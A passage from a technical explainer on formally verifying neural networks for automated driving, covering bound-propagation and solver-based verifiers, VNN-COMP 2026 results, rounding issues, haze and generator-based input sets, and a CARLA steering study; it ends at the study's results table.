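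Retraining also makes invalid images more harmful. An engineer may waste some time on a test image of a 5 that has turned into a 1, but training on that image with its old label teaches the network to read a 1 as a 5. People should therefore check the labels of generated failures before anyone trains on them. Testers also need a fresh set of images after retraining, because the network was trained on the old ones.

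## Proving properties of a network: how verifiers work and how far they scale

An image test tries one strength of haze or brightness at a time, whereas a formal verifier covers a whole range in one calculation. The engineer has to supply three things:

- an input set, such as all images whose colour values each lie within 1 of those in a photograph of a stop sign
- the network, including its weights
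- a forbidden output set, such as all outputs in which another type of sign scores at least as high as "stop sign"

The verifier then looks for an input in the set that leads to a forbidden output. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. Otherwise it stops without an answer, usually because it has run out of time.

Running the network on every image in the set is impossible. A colour picture of 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700 colour values, and if each can stay the same or move up or down by 1, there are 3^2,700 images, a number with 1,289 digits. Verifiers calculate with ranges instead. Take the sign network whose score depends on the added brightness b:

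score = ReLU(b − 45) + ReLU(45 − b) − 2

The network passes at brightness b = 40 and b = 50 but fails at b = 45. For any b from 48 to 50, the first ReLU outputs between 3 and 5 and the second outputs 0, so the score lies between 1 and 3. This proves that the network gets the sign right at every brightness in that range.

### Bounding the output of a small network

The main methods differ in how tightly they can bound the output, which a network with two inputs is enough to show. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the output is

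y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), with z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁

The output is the distance between the two inputs, so it can't exceed 1. Suppose that outputs above 1.5 are forbidden.

The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates a lower and upper limit for each neuron's value. Here z₁ and z₂ both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to rule out 1.5. For y to reach 2, z₁ and z₂ would both have to be 1, which is impossible because z₂ is always −z₁. The method ignores such relationships between neurons at every layer, so in a deep network the bounds usually become too wide to prove anything.

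Linear relaxation keeps the connections. CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, replaces each bent ReLU function with one straight line above it and one below. If a neuron's input z can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

In the example l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Adding the two upper lines gives

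y ≤ (z₁ + 1)/2 + (z₂ + 1)/2 = 1 + (z₁ + z₂)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the bound is exact. The lower bound depends on the slopes α. Setting both to 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is also exact, but setting the first to 1 and the second to 0 gives y ≥ x₁ − x₂, which can be as low as −1. An extension called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes.

Splitting the problem into cases also works. If x₁ is at least x₂, the first ReLU passes its input on and the second outputs 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Within each case, even interval bounds give the right answer.

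### Branch and bound

Linear relaxation is rarely exact. A slightly different network shows where it falls short:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Its maximum is also 1. Interval bounds give 2 again, and the two upper lines add up to x₁ + 0.5, which can reach 1.5. To prove that y never exceeds 1.2, a verifier has to split:

1. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first at most 1, which settles this case.
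2. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the relaxed bound is still 1.5, so the verifier splits again.
   - If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, then y = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1.
   - If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, then y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the network's output in each case, discards the cases it has proved and splits the rest. A neuron needs no split if its input can't change sign within the case. Since k undecided neurons can produce up to 2^k cases, tighter bounds save time both by settling more cases and by leaving fewer neurons undecided. The β-CROWN method builds the conditions of each case into the linear bounds, which lets a graphics processor work on many cases at once.

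A verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the unit square into quarters, interval bounds can prove y ≤ 1 for the first network. Splitting inputs suits networks with only a few of them, but an image has thousands. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research centre CEA-List, therefore splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ones.

### Constraint solvers and reachable sets

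Another approach translates the whole network into constraints and gives them to a solver. In mixed-integer programming, each ReLU with input z and output h gets an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u × a, h ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

These constraints force h to equal z when a is 1 and to equal 0 when a is 0. The solver then looks for the largest possible output. If it lets a take fractional values, the constraints allow exactly the region between the ReLU and CROWN's upper line, so the solver starts from the same kind of relaxation as CROWN and then branches on a.

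Reluplex, published by Guy Katz and colleagues in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It starts without the ReLU conditions, then repairs those that its current solution violates. It splits a neuron into active and inactive cases only when repeated repairs fail. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of neuron states is impossible, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it.

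NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, calculates the set of values that each layer can produce and checks whether the final set overlaps the set of forbidden outputs. It represents each set as a "star", which consists of a centre point, several directions, and linear limits on how far the set extends along them. In the first example, the possible pairs (z₁, z₂) form a line from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). The ReLU layer folds this line into two pieces, from (0, 1) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the sum is at most 1 on both. Interval bounds replace the line with the full square around it, whose corner at (1, 1) produces the loose bound of 2.

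NNV's exact mode splits a star whenever a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative within it, so the number of stars can grow as fast as the number of cases in branch and bound. Its approximate mode keeps a single, larger star. If a property fails, the exact mode can construct the full set of counterexamples, which may help engineers see a pattern they would miss with only one.

A sound verifier never calls a false property proved, and a complete one always reaches an answer given enough time. The table assumes exact arithmetic and a program without bugs:

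| Method | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Yes | No |
| Linear relaxation (CROWN, α-CROWN) | Yes | No |
| Branch and bound on neurons | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks |
| Constraint solving (Reluplex, Marabou, mixed-integer programming) | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks |
| Exact star sets | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks |
| Approximate star sets | Yes | No |
| Sampling that treats "no failure found" as a proof | No | No |

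"Enough time" can be very long. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, like 3-SAT.

### The 2026 competition

An annual competition tests verifiers on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost.

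| Tool | Place | Solved | Share of 3,373 | Answers penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,991 | 59% | 0 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 41% | 58 |

α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Its answers comprised 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

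Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. Vibecheck combines most of the methods above, including linear bounds, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. An older verifier from the same university, nnenum, solved fewer than half as many instances.

The totals make verification look somewhat easier than it is, because almost a third of the instances (1,080) concern two small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons each. α,β-CROWN solved all of these and 91% of the rest. Its lead in the ranking doesn't depend on these instances, because every benchmark counts equally towards the final score.

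The older ACAS Xu benchmark shows how much faster the tools have become. It consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, but never branches. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs, which gives an idea of what branching contributes. The comparison is a little unfair to SuperSimple, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed the instances that CROWN alone could prove.

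### Results on driving networks

Four of the benchmarks involve driving tasks. These are α,β-CROWN's results:

| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced YOLO (object detection) | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO (traffic sign detection) | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |

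NeuralSAT and Vibecheck each proved 64 of the 72 YOLO properties, and most of the proofs took just over two seconds, but the network is very small. Its designers started from YOLOv2, a detector from 2016, and replaced the backbone, the large part that extracts features from the image, with a much smaller network. They also trained it to resist small disturbances. Its input is 52 by 52 pixels. The usual input for the original YOLOv2 has 64 times as many pixels, and a full-HD camera frame has 767 times as many. The detector in the stop-sign use case has to find signs 80 metres away. At that distance, a sign 0.9 metres wide would be half a pixel wide in a 52-pixel image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view.

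The traffic sign networks are classifiers trained on the German benchmark that Stallkamp and colleagues introduced, with inputs of 30 to 64 pixels on each side. Their designers limited nearly all the weights to +1 or −1 to save memory and power. The 45 instances cover nine photographs and let every colour value change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. No tool proved any of the properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 instances, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one, so an engineer who used only PyRAT would have missed nearly all of these weaknesses. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, since the best of the three networks classifies 96% of the German test images correctly.

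Four tools solved every CCTSDB-YOLO instance. That benchmark also involves object detection, but only two input values vary, so a verifier can cut the input set into small pieces. On the adaptive cruise control benchmark, which has 50 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported counterexamples for 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to more than 50, at least one property was reported as both proved and violated. The competition penalised no tool for this, probably because of its rules on rounding.

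### What limits the size of a network

The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on how many neurons can change sign within the input set than on the number of weights. A narrow set leaves most of the signs fixed. α,β-CROWN, for example, proved all 18 properties in a benchmark for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Some of these properties let a single pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 colour values vary.

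How hard a network is to verify depends partly on how its designers arranged the calculation. The ReluSplitter benchmark shows this by rewriting a network so that it calculates the same outputs but has more undecided neurons. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 instances, but PyRAT solved 78% and SuperSimple 43%.

Verifiers can time out on wider input sets even when the network is small. Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers with a method designed to make them easier to verify. α,β-CROWN then had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 robustness queries per network. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, or 5%. Those timeouts alone would take one machine almost 35 days.

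These gaps can hide which network is better. Two of the classifiers sort small photographs into ten classes, and Kaulen tested them on changes of up to 2/255 of the colour range:

| Network | Accuracy | Proved correct and robust | Timeouts | Possible maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |

The verifier proves fewer properties of the wider network, but that network could be the more robust one if most of the properties that timed out do hold. Someone who chose by the number of proofs might pick the less robust network.

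Training a network to be easy to verify also makes it less accurate. For changes of up to 8/255, the timeouts fell to about 1.3%, but the networks classified only 57% to 58% of ordinary images correctly. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the same images correctly, and a carmaker could not accept such a large drop in a pedestrian detector.

The gap is widest for the newest driving systems, which use large models trained on images and text. According to Zheng and colleagues, formally verifying these models directly runs into severe problems of scale and specification. They recommend verifying smaller components and the interfaces between them instead. For example, a team could verify the module that picks which vehicle to follow, which works on a short list of bounding boxes, and only test the detector that produces those boxes.

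### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs and can contain bugs. The competition penalised 94 answers from NeuralSAT (3.4% of its definite answers), 58 from nnenum (4.0%) and one from α,β-CROWN. Most of these errors, 86 of NeuralSAT's and 54 of nnenum's, were on the sentence classifiers.

The count of penalised answers mixes very different kinds of error. Engineers lose some time if a tool reports a violation with a missing or invalid counterexample, but they may release an unsafe network if it reports a false property as proved. Agate, a new tool, had 955 penalised answers, but its author attributed its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

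Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on the input, but a false proof comes to light only if another tool finds a counterexample. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances of a benchmark with two small vision transformers, taking about a second for each. α,β-CROWN proved 123, some of which took more than a minute. ACT may have a much better method for these networks, or it may have a bug. The competition results don't show which, because the benchmark's designers had already removed most images for which an attack finds a counterexample. The designers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT had ten penalised answers elsewhere in the competition.

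Benchmarks with known answers help with this problem. SAT ReLU consists of 100 random logical formulas converted into small networks. A network has a counterexample exactly when its formula has a solution, which half of the formulas do. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN and CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, were penalised only on these two benchmarks, which contain 160 of the 3,373 instances. Other tools may well make similar errors on ordinary benchmarks without anyone noticing.

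In *Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) used mathematical analysis to construct problems with known answers. They found several faults in how widely used verifiers handle numerical tolerances, and one programming bug.

### Rounding

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, because the computer has no room for the last digit of the first sum. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, the result is 1. A graphics processor may add a neuron's inputs in a different order from the verifier, and the order may even change between runs. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking network calculations across different hardware, warns that a proof over real numbers can certify a network that fails on an actual computer.

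The competition changed its rules in 2026 to deal with rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Now the input must satisfy the limits exactly. If the output misses the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't refute another tool's proof. This would explain the contradiction in the cruise control benchmark.

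Engineers can avoid most borderline cases by requiring a margin, for example that the score for "stop sign" be at least 0.01 higher than every other score. A proof of this property guarantees that "stop sign" still has the highest score after rounding, as long as the rounding errors are smaller than the margin.

PyRAT accounts for rounding in its bounds, but its developers claim this only for calculations on a CPU. It competed on a CPU-only machine in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026.

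Some researchers verify the code that implements a network, including its rounding, instead of a mathematical model of the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on such programs, using a benchmark with known answers. Overall, 3% of the verdicts were wrong. Many tools also gave few definite verdicts. 2LS, for example, gave one for 14 of 912 programs.

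The network in the car may also differ from the one the engineers verified, for example because its chip stores the weights with fewer digits. A proof about the verified network may then not hold for the one in the car. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of NNV, which can verify a network for a range of weights. If the rounded weights lie within that range, the proof covers them too.

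### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also record why a property holds, so that a much simpler program can check its reasoning. For the first example, the record needs only three facts:

- ReLU(z₁) ≤ (z₁ + 1)/2
- ReLU(z₂) ≤ (z₂ + 1)/2
- z₁ + z₂ = 0

The checker confirms each fact and adds them up using exact fractions to get y ≤ 1. For branch and bound, the record also lists the cases, and the checker confirms that they cover the whole input set and that each has a valid proof.

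Omri Isac and colleagues described such a method in 2022 for verifiers based on the simplex algorithm. Others have since extended the idea, and Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require such proofs in the competition. At present, a tool has to give evidence when it reports a counterexample, but not when it reports that a property holds.

Checkable proofs would matter for certification, because car standards require confidence in the tools that produce safety evidence. A short checker is easier to inspect than a large verifier, and if the checker can be trusted, it matters less whether a person or an AI agent wrote the verifier. However, the proofs can be very large, since a proof with a million cases must record all of them. A checked proof that describes the network with exact numbers also does not account for rounding in the car's computer.

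### Probabilistic guarantees

When an exact analysis would take too long, some tools produce a statement about most of the inputs instead of all of them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes NNV's version of this approach, which its developers say scales better to larger networks and inputs. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no knowledge of the network's internal structure.

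In its simplest form, the tool runs the network on random inputs from the set and estimates a region that contains the outputs. It then draws a fresh sample and enlarges the region to fit all the new outputs. With 2,995 fresh inputs, we can have 95% confidence that the region contains the outputs of at least 99.9% of the input set. The calculation is the same as for test frames without a miss. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the network, so the method would also work for a full-size detector.

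The remaining 0.1% can contain the inputs that matter. In the first example, the output exceeds 0.97 on only 0.09% of the input square. A tool could therefore correctly report 0.97 as the upper limit for 99.9% of the inputs, even though the output reaches 1 at two corners of the square. In an image with thousands of colour values, a harmful combination may be too rare for random sampling to find but easy to find for an attacker who searches for it.

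Such methods can work well when a network has few inputs. SobolBox, which combines sampling with a search for extreme outputs, solved every instance of two benchmarks, one with two inputs and one with four, without any penalised answers. On a third, with five inputs and an image generator inside the network, two of its 21 answers were wrong. Its developer describes its proofs as high-confidence but unsound.

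A probabilistic guarantee also depends on how the tool draws its samples. It suits random sensor noise better than deliberate attacks, provided the sampled noise resembles the real camera's. Even then, 99.9% is modest for a camera that takes ten frames a second.

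## Choosing what to prove about a camera image

A verifier needs its input set written as constraints on numbers, which for a camera image are pixel values. Nobody can write "the picture contains a pedestrian" in this form, which is why engineers need a neural network to find pedestrians. A pedestrian can stand anywhere and wear anything, so no range of brightness for any pixel separates pictures with a pedestrian from pictures without one.

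Letting a verifier consider every possible pixel value isn't useful. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that the verifier always finds counterexamples, but experts reject them because they are too far from anything seen on a road (images without texture, for example).

Most verification work uses a pixel ball, the set of all images in which every pixel value is within a fixed radius of its value in one labelled photograph. This suits sensor noise and small deliberate attacks, but not weather or darkness. Suppose the lettering on a stop sign has a brightness of 0.8 and the background 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nightfall can darken the lettering by 0.25, so the ball needs a radius of at least 0.25 to include the night image. But a ball of that size also contains an image in which both have a brightness of 0.55 and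 the lettering has vanished. As Ghalan and colleagues point out, a ball large enough to include a night image also includes images that no camera can produce. If the network fails on one of those, engineers learn nothing about how it performs at night.

### Networks with few inputs

Some driving networks take in measurements instead of pixels, so engineers can write properties for them directly. The network in nn-dependability-kit that picks the vehicle to follow has ten input slots for bounding boxes. In Cheng and colleagues' example, the detector has found eight vehicles, so slots 9 and 10 are empty. The input constraints state that these slots are empty, and the forbidden outputs are "box 9" and "box 10". The verifier searches for any arrangement of vehicles that makes the network choose an empty slot. The paper shows how to set up this check but gives no result.

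A proof would cover every arrangement within the stated limits, but the property is modest, since a line of ordinary code could reject an empty slot. The proof also wouldn't check whether the boxes are correct. If the detector misses the car ahead, the network can pick the wrong vehicle without violating the property.

In their 2017 paper on safety-critical networks, Cheng and colleagues verified a more demanding property of a network that suggests motorway manoeuvres. The network takes 84 numbers describing the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles in each direction and the road, and outputs a probability distribution over sideways speed and acceleration. According to the abstract, the network must never suggest a move to the right when a vehicle is there. The published results cover the left side instead, requiring the mean suggested speed to the left to stay below a limit when a vehicle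 is there.

| Network size | Highest mean speed to the left (m/s) | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 | 5 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 | 11 minutes |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 | 3.7 hours |
| 4 × 60 | Not found, but proved to be at most 3 | 3.1 hours |

All these networks learned from the same data, which Cheng and colleagues had first checked for examples of the forbidden move, but some of them still broke the rule. A car moving sideways at 0.47 metres per second takes 7.5 seconds to cross a 3.5-metre lane, but at 2.11 metres per second it takes only 1.7 seconds. The proof for the largest network is weak, because a car moving sideways at 3 metres per second would cross the lane in 1.2 seconds.

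A limit on the mean can also fail to rule out fast sideways movement. If the network assigns a probability of 80% to staying in lane and 20% to moving left at 2.5 metres per second, the mean is only 0.5 metres per second.

### Bounding a predicted box

For a detector, the property has to describe how far a predicted box may move. The natural measure is intersection over union (IoU), but calculating it involves multiplication and division, and most verifiers work with linear limits. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) first use an existing verifier to calculate a range for each of the box's four coordinates. Their own tool, IBP IoU (later renamed VerifIoU), then finds the lowest IoU of any box within those ranges.

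Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square, and each edge of the predicted box can be up to 10 pixels away from the true edge. Simple interval arithmetic bounds the overlap and the union separately. The overlap is at least 6,400 pixels and the union at most 18,000, so the IoU is at least 0.36. But no single box has both that overlap and that union. Cohen and colleagues use the fact that the IoU falls whenever an edge moves away from its true position, so the worst box must be one of the 16 combinations of extreme edge positions. Here it is the smallest box, 80 pixels square, with an IoU of 0.64. If the property requires an IoU of at least 0.5, only their method can prove it.

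They tried both methods on synthetic images of an airport runway. With white noise of up to 0.0004, the exact method proved an IoU of at least 0.5 for 97% of the boxes, compared with 25% for interval arithmetic. With twice as much noise, the figures fell to 28% and zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0004 is only about a tenth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The exact method worked better for uniform changes in brightness, proving the same IoU bound for 67% of the boxes with changes of up to 0.008, or about two steps.

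The boxes were least stable when the aircraft was far from the runway. In one distant image, the guaranteed IoU dropped to 0.34 for a brightness change of only 0.002. An error of a few pixels lowers the IoU of a small box more than that of a large one, so a stop sign 80 metres away would probably cause the same difficulty.

The networks in these experiments are small and output exactly one box. A detector such as YOLO outputs many candidate boxes and then removes duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression, which the method does not yet cover. The reduced YOLO benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe avoids this step by checking the network's 845 candidate boxes directly. Its property requires only that at least one box still predicts the right object with enough confidence, so a network could satisfy it while also outputting boxes for cars that aren't there.

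### Describing haze with one number

Weather changes all the pixels of an image together, and a formula can express this. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, describe haze of strength ε as

hazy pixel = (1 − ε) × clear pixel + ε × haze colour

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a single plain colour. Because every pixel depends on the same ε, the input set is a line of images instead of a ball. Paterson and colleagues added this formula to the verifier Marabou, which searches for a value of ε, up to a chosen limit, at which a wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. They used DeepCert's formulas for contrast and blur only in tests.

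Much of the benefit disappears without the formula. The MetaRoom benchmark in the verification competition covers movements of a camera in a room. Its designers calculate how each pixel changes, then give the verifier a separate range for every pixel. This ignores how the pixels change together, so the set again contains impossible images. The movements are also tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

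DeepCert's test mode finds the haze strength at which a network starts to fail by binary search. It tries ε = 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and keeps halving the interval until it is narrower than 0.002. This assumes that a network that passes at one strength also passes at all lower ones. For one small photograph of an everyday object, that was wrong:

| Haze strength | Result |
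|---|---|
| 0.05 | Correct |
| 0.0723 | Wrong |
| 0.15 | Wrong |
| 0.18 | Correct |
| 0.2 | Correct |
| 0.365 | Wrong |

The test gave 0.365 as the limit. The network passed at 0.25, so the test did not check lower strengths and missed the failure that Marabou found at 0.0723.

Paterson and colleagues ran the proofs on two small traffic-sign networks, which classify 82% and 85% of clear speed-limit signs correctly. They used 30 images of signs with the same speed limit, and for each image the proven limit matched the one found by testing. The proofs also showed that the pixel change a network withstands is a poor guide to how much haze it tolerates. For one image, a pixel change of 0.002 misled the first network, while the second withstood changes up to 0.006. Yet the first network tolerated more haze (0.623 compared with 0.525). For another image, both networks failed at a pixel change of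 0.002, but one tolerated twice as much haze as the other.

Good results in haze can also be misleading. Two larger networks appeared almost unaffected by haze for one speed limit because they assign that label to an image that contains only haze.

### The haze result for the stop-sign detector

The stop-sign use case relies on DeepCert for evidence about fog. Hawkins reports that the selected network, "Model 3b", keeps the required mean average precision (mAP) of 0.9 up to a haze strength of 0.5. Hawkins says DeepCert provides both test and formal verification evidence, but does not specify which kind this result is.

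The result Hawkins reports is almost certainly from testing, since Hawkins introduces it by explaining that the team ran tests to find the strength at which the network fails. DeepCert proves properties of a single image's label, whereas mAP depends on the boxes and confidences across a whole data set, and the published method has no formula for mAP. The network in the use case is a YOLO detector, while Paterson and colleagues verified only their smallest classifiers. Their paper also has a Model 3B, a speed-limit sign classifier that they tested for haze but did not verify. Hawkins doesn't explain whether the shared name is a coincidence.

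The result therefore doesn't show what happens between the tested strengths. Even at a tested strength, an average over many images hides failures in a few of them. Hawkins' stated aim was to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but the result includes no human score.

A haze strength of 0.5 is also milder than it sounds. In the Koschmieder fog model, it corresponds to viewing a sign from 80 metres away when visibility is 346 metres. If visibility drops to 200 metres, the haze strength for the same sign rises to 0.70, beyond the range in which the detector met its requirement.

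An engineer who wanted a proof could combine the two methods. For each photograph, the engineer would try to prove that the detector reports the sign with an IoU of at least 0.5 at every haze strength from 0 to 0.5. This seems feasible, at least for small networks, because only one number varies, and it was feasible for the competition's small sign detector with two varying inputs. The share of signs with a proof would be a guaranteed minimum for the detection rate on that data set.

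### Putting an image generator before the network

A generative network can supply images for conditions that no simple formula describes. It turns a few numbers into a picture, and the verifier treats the generator and the perception network as one network whose only inputs are those numbers.

The competition's cGAN benchmark works this way. According to Ladner and colleagues, its generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four noise values that control the surroundings. It produces an image of up to 64 by 64 pixels, from which a second network estimates the distance. The estimate must stay within a range slightly wider than the range of input distances, so for inputs between 20 and 21 metres it might have to lie between 19.5 and 21.5. The two networks were trained together, so a proof shows that they agree but is little evidence of how a detector in a real car would behave.

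The noise values are also hard to interpret. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, argue that they have no direct physical meaning, so a range of them doesn't correspond to any clear range of conditions. Their own generator takes the vehicle's state, which determines the geometry of the picture, and a few physical quantities such as lighting, which mainly change its appearance. It reproduced unseen frames more faithfully than earlier generators with up to 130 times as many parameters.

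*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) simplifies the generator further by using a model that generates each image from the physical state alone. This makes verification easier, but each state has only one image, so the proof doesn't cover changes in light or weather.

Akinwande and colleagues applied their verification procedure to emergency braking, where each picture affects how hard the car brakes and therefore what the next picture shows. The procedure divides the possible starting states into cells. It first simulates many runs from each cell, looking for a failure. If it finds none, it calculates all the states the car could reach, splits the cell if the bounds are too loose, and finally works backwards from the unsafe states. With an older generator that produces grey images, it settled every cell, whereas the best previous verifier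 had left 38% of the state space undecided. With their own generator and colour images, it settled over 80%.

A cell is settled when it has either a proof or a failure, so settling every cell doesn't mean that the car always brakes in time. The calculation also lets the lighting change independently at every step, which is stricter than most real drives. It can also be less strict than real driving, which is more serious, because the proof doesn't cover a dirty lens or an unusually shaped car if the generator never draws one.

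### Proving properties of the last layers

Cheng, Huang and colleagues avoid pixels by starting the proof inside the network. They studied a network from Audi that takes in camera images and calculates the next point the car should drive to. One property was that it must never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. To check this, an engineer follows these steps:

1. Choose a layer close to the output.
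2. Train a small extra network to tell from that layer's neurons whether the road bends to the right.
3. Run the training images through the main network and record the range of each neuron in the layer, for example −0.1 to 0.6.
4. Ask a verifier whether any values within these ranges make the extra network report a right-hand bend while the main network suggests steering far to the left.
5. In the car, check that the neurons stay within the recorded ranges.

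This is assume-guarantee verification, in which the proof holds under an assumption that a runtime monitor then checks. The verifier doesn't analyse the earlier layers, so their size doesn't matter. Ranges for single neurons were often too loose, so Cheng and colleagues also recorded the range of differences between neighbouring neurons.

They proved the property about steering far to the left. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend, and suspect that the network itself is at fault. For other properties, the method failed at step 2. An extra network trained to recognise vehicles in the adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because the main network's last layers had discarded that information, which wasn't needed to choose a direction.

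The monitor can't detect the extra network's errors. If 10% of images show a right-hand bend and the extra network misses 2% of those, the proof leaves out 0.2% of all images, or 72 an hour at ten frames a second. The recorded ranges also came from one stretch of the A9 motorway, so the monitor might raise frequent alarms elsewhere.

Another option is to start from the safety of the whole system. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives conditions on a perception network's outputs that are enough to keep the system safe, using an aircraft that taxis by camera as its example. The conditions don't mention pixels. Someone still has to show that the network meets them, or monitor whether it does in operation.

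### The CARLA steering study

In September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues published a study comparing proofs about camera images with simulated drives. They trained networks to steer a car in the CARLA simulator on a highway and an urban arterial road. For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The car travelled at a constant 32 km/h.

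To keep verification manageable, small networks were trained to imitate a larger one, a process known as distillation. The small networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons, and those for the highway take images of only 84 by 28 pixels.

For each of many positions along the road, the simulator rendered one clear image and one in the difficult condition. The verifier then covered all the blends between them:

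image(s) = clear image + s × (difficult image − clear image), with s from 0 to 1

Ghalan and colleagues first tried the Koschmieder model for fog. It reproduced the simulator's fog reasonably well, but the networks reacted far more strongly to the model's fog than to the simulator's, so the researchers abandoned the model. They also rejected pairs of real photographs, because the two in each pair came from separate drives and showed slightly different views.

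**From lane width to steering error.** The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. If the steering is wrong by a constant angle Δδ for T seconds, a car with speed v and wheelbase L drifts sideways by

y = v² × T² × Δδ / (2L)

With T = 1.85 seconds and L = 3.005 metres, a steering error of 0.84 degrees (0.0120 of the maximum angle of 70 degrees) uses up the 0.668 metres. The tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed. At 100 km/h, the same formula gives less than a tenth of a degree.

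The verifier bounds how far a blend can move the steering from its value on the clear image. The blend can have a different strength at each position on the road. The verifier averages the deviation over all positions and certifies the network if no combination of strengths pushes the average beyond 0.0120. The arterial road has 133 positions, so testing every combination of ten strengths would take 10^133 runs, while the verifier's calculation takes a few minutes on one graphics processor.

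The 16 test cases gave these results:

| Condition | Highway, clear-trained | Highway, mixed-trained | Arterial, clear-trained | Arterial, mixed-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | In lane, certified | In lane, certified | In lane, certified | In lane, certified |
| Fog | In lane, certified | In lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | In lane, not certified |
| Night | Left lane, not certified | In lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | In lane, not certified |
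| Low sun | Left lane, not certified | In lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | In lane, certified |

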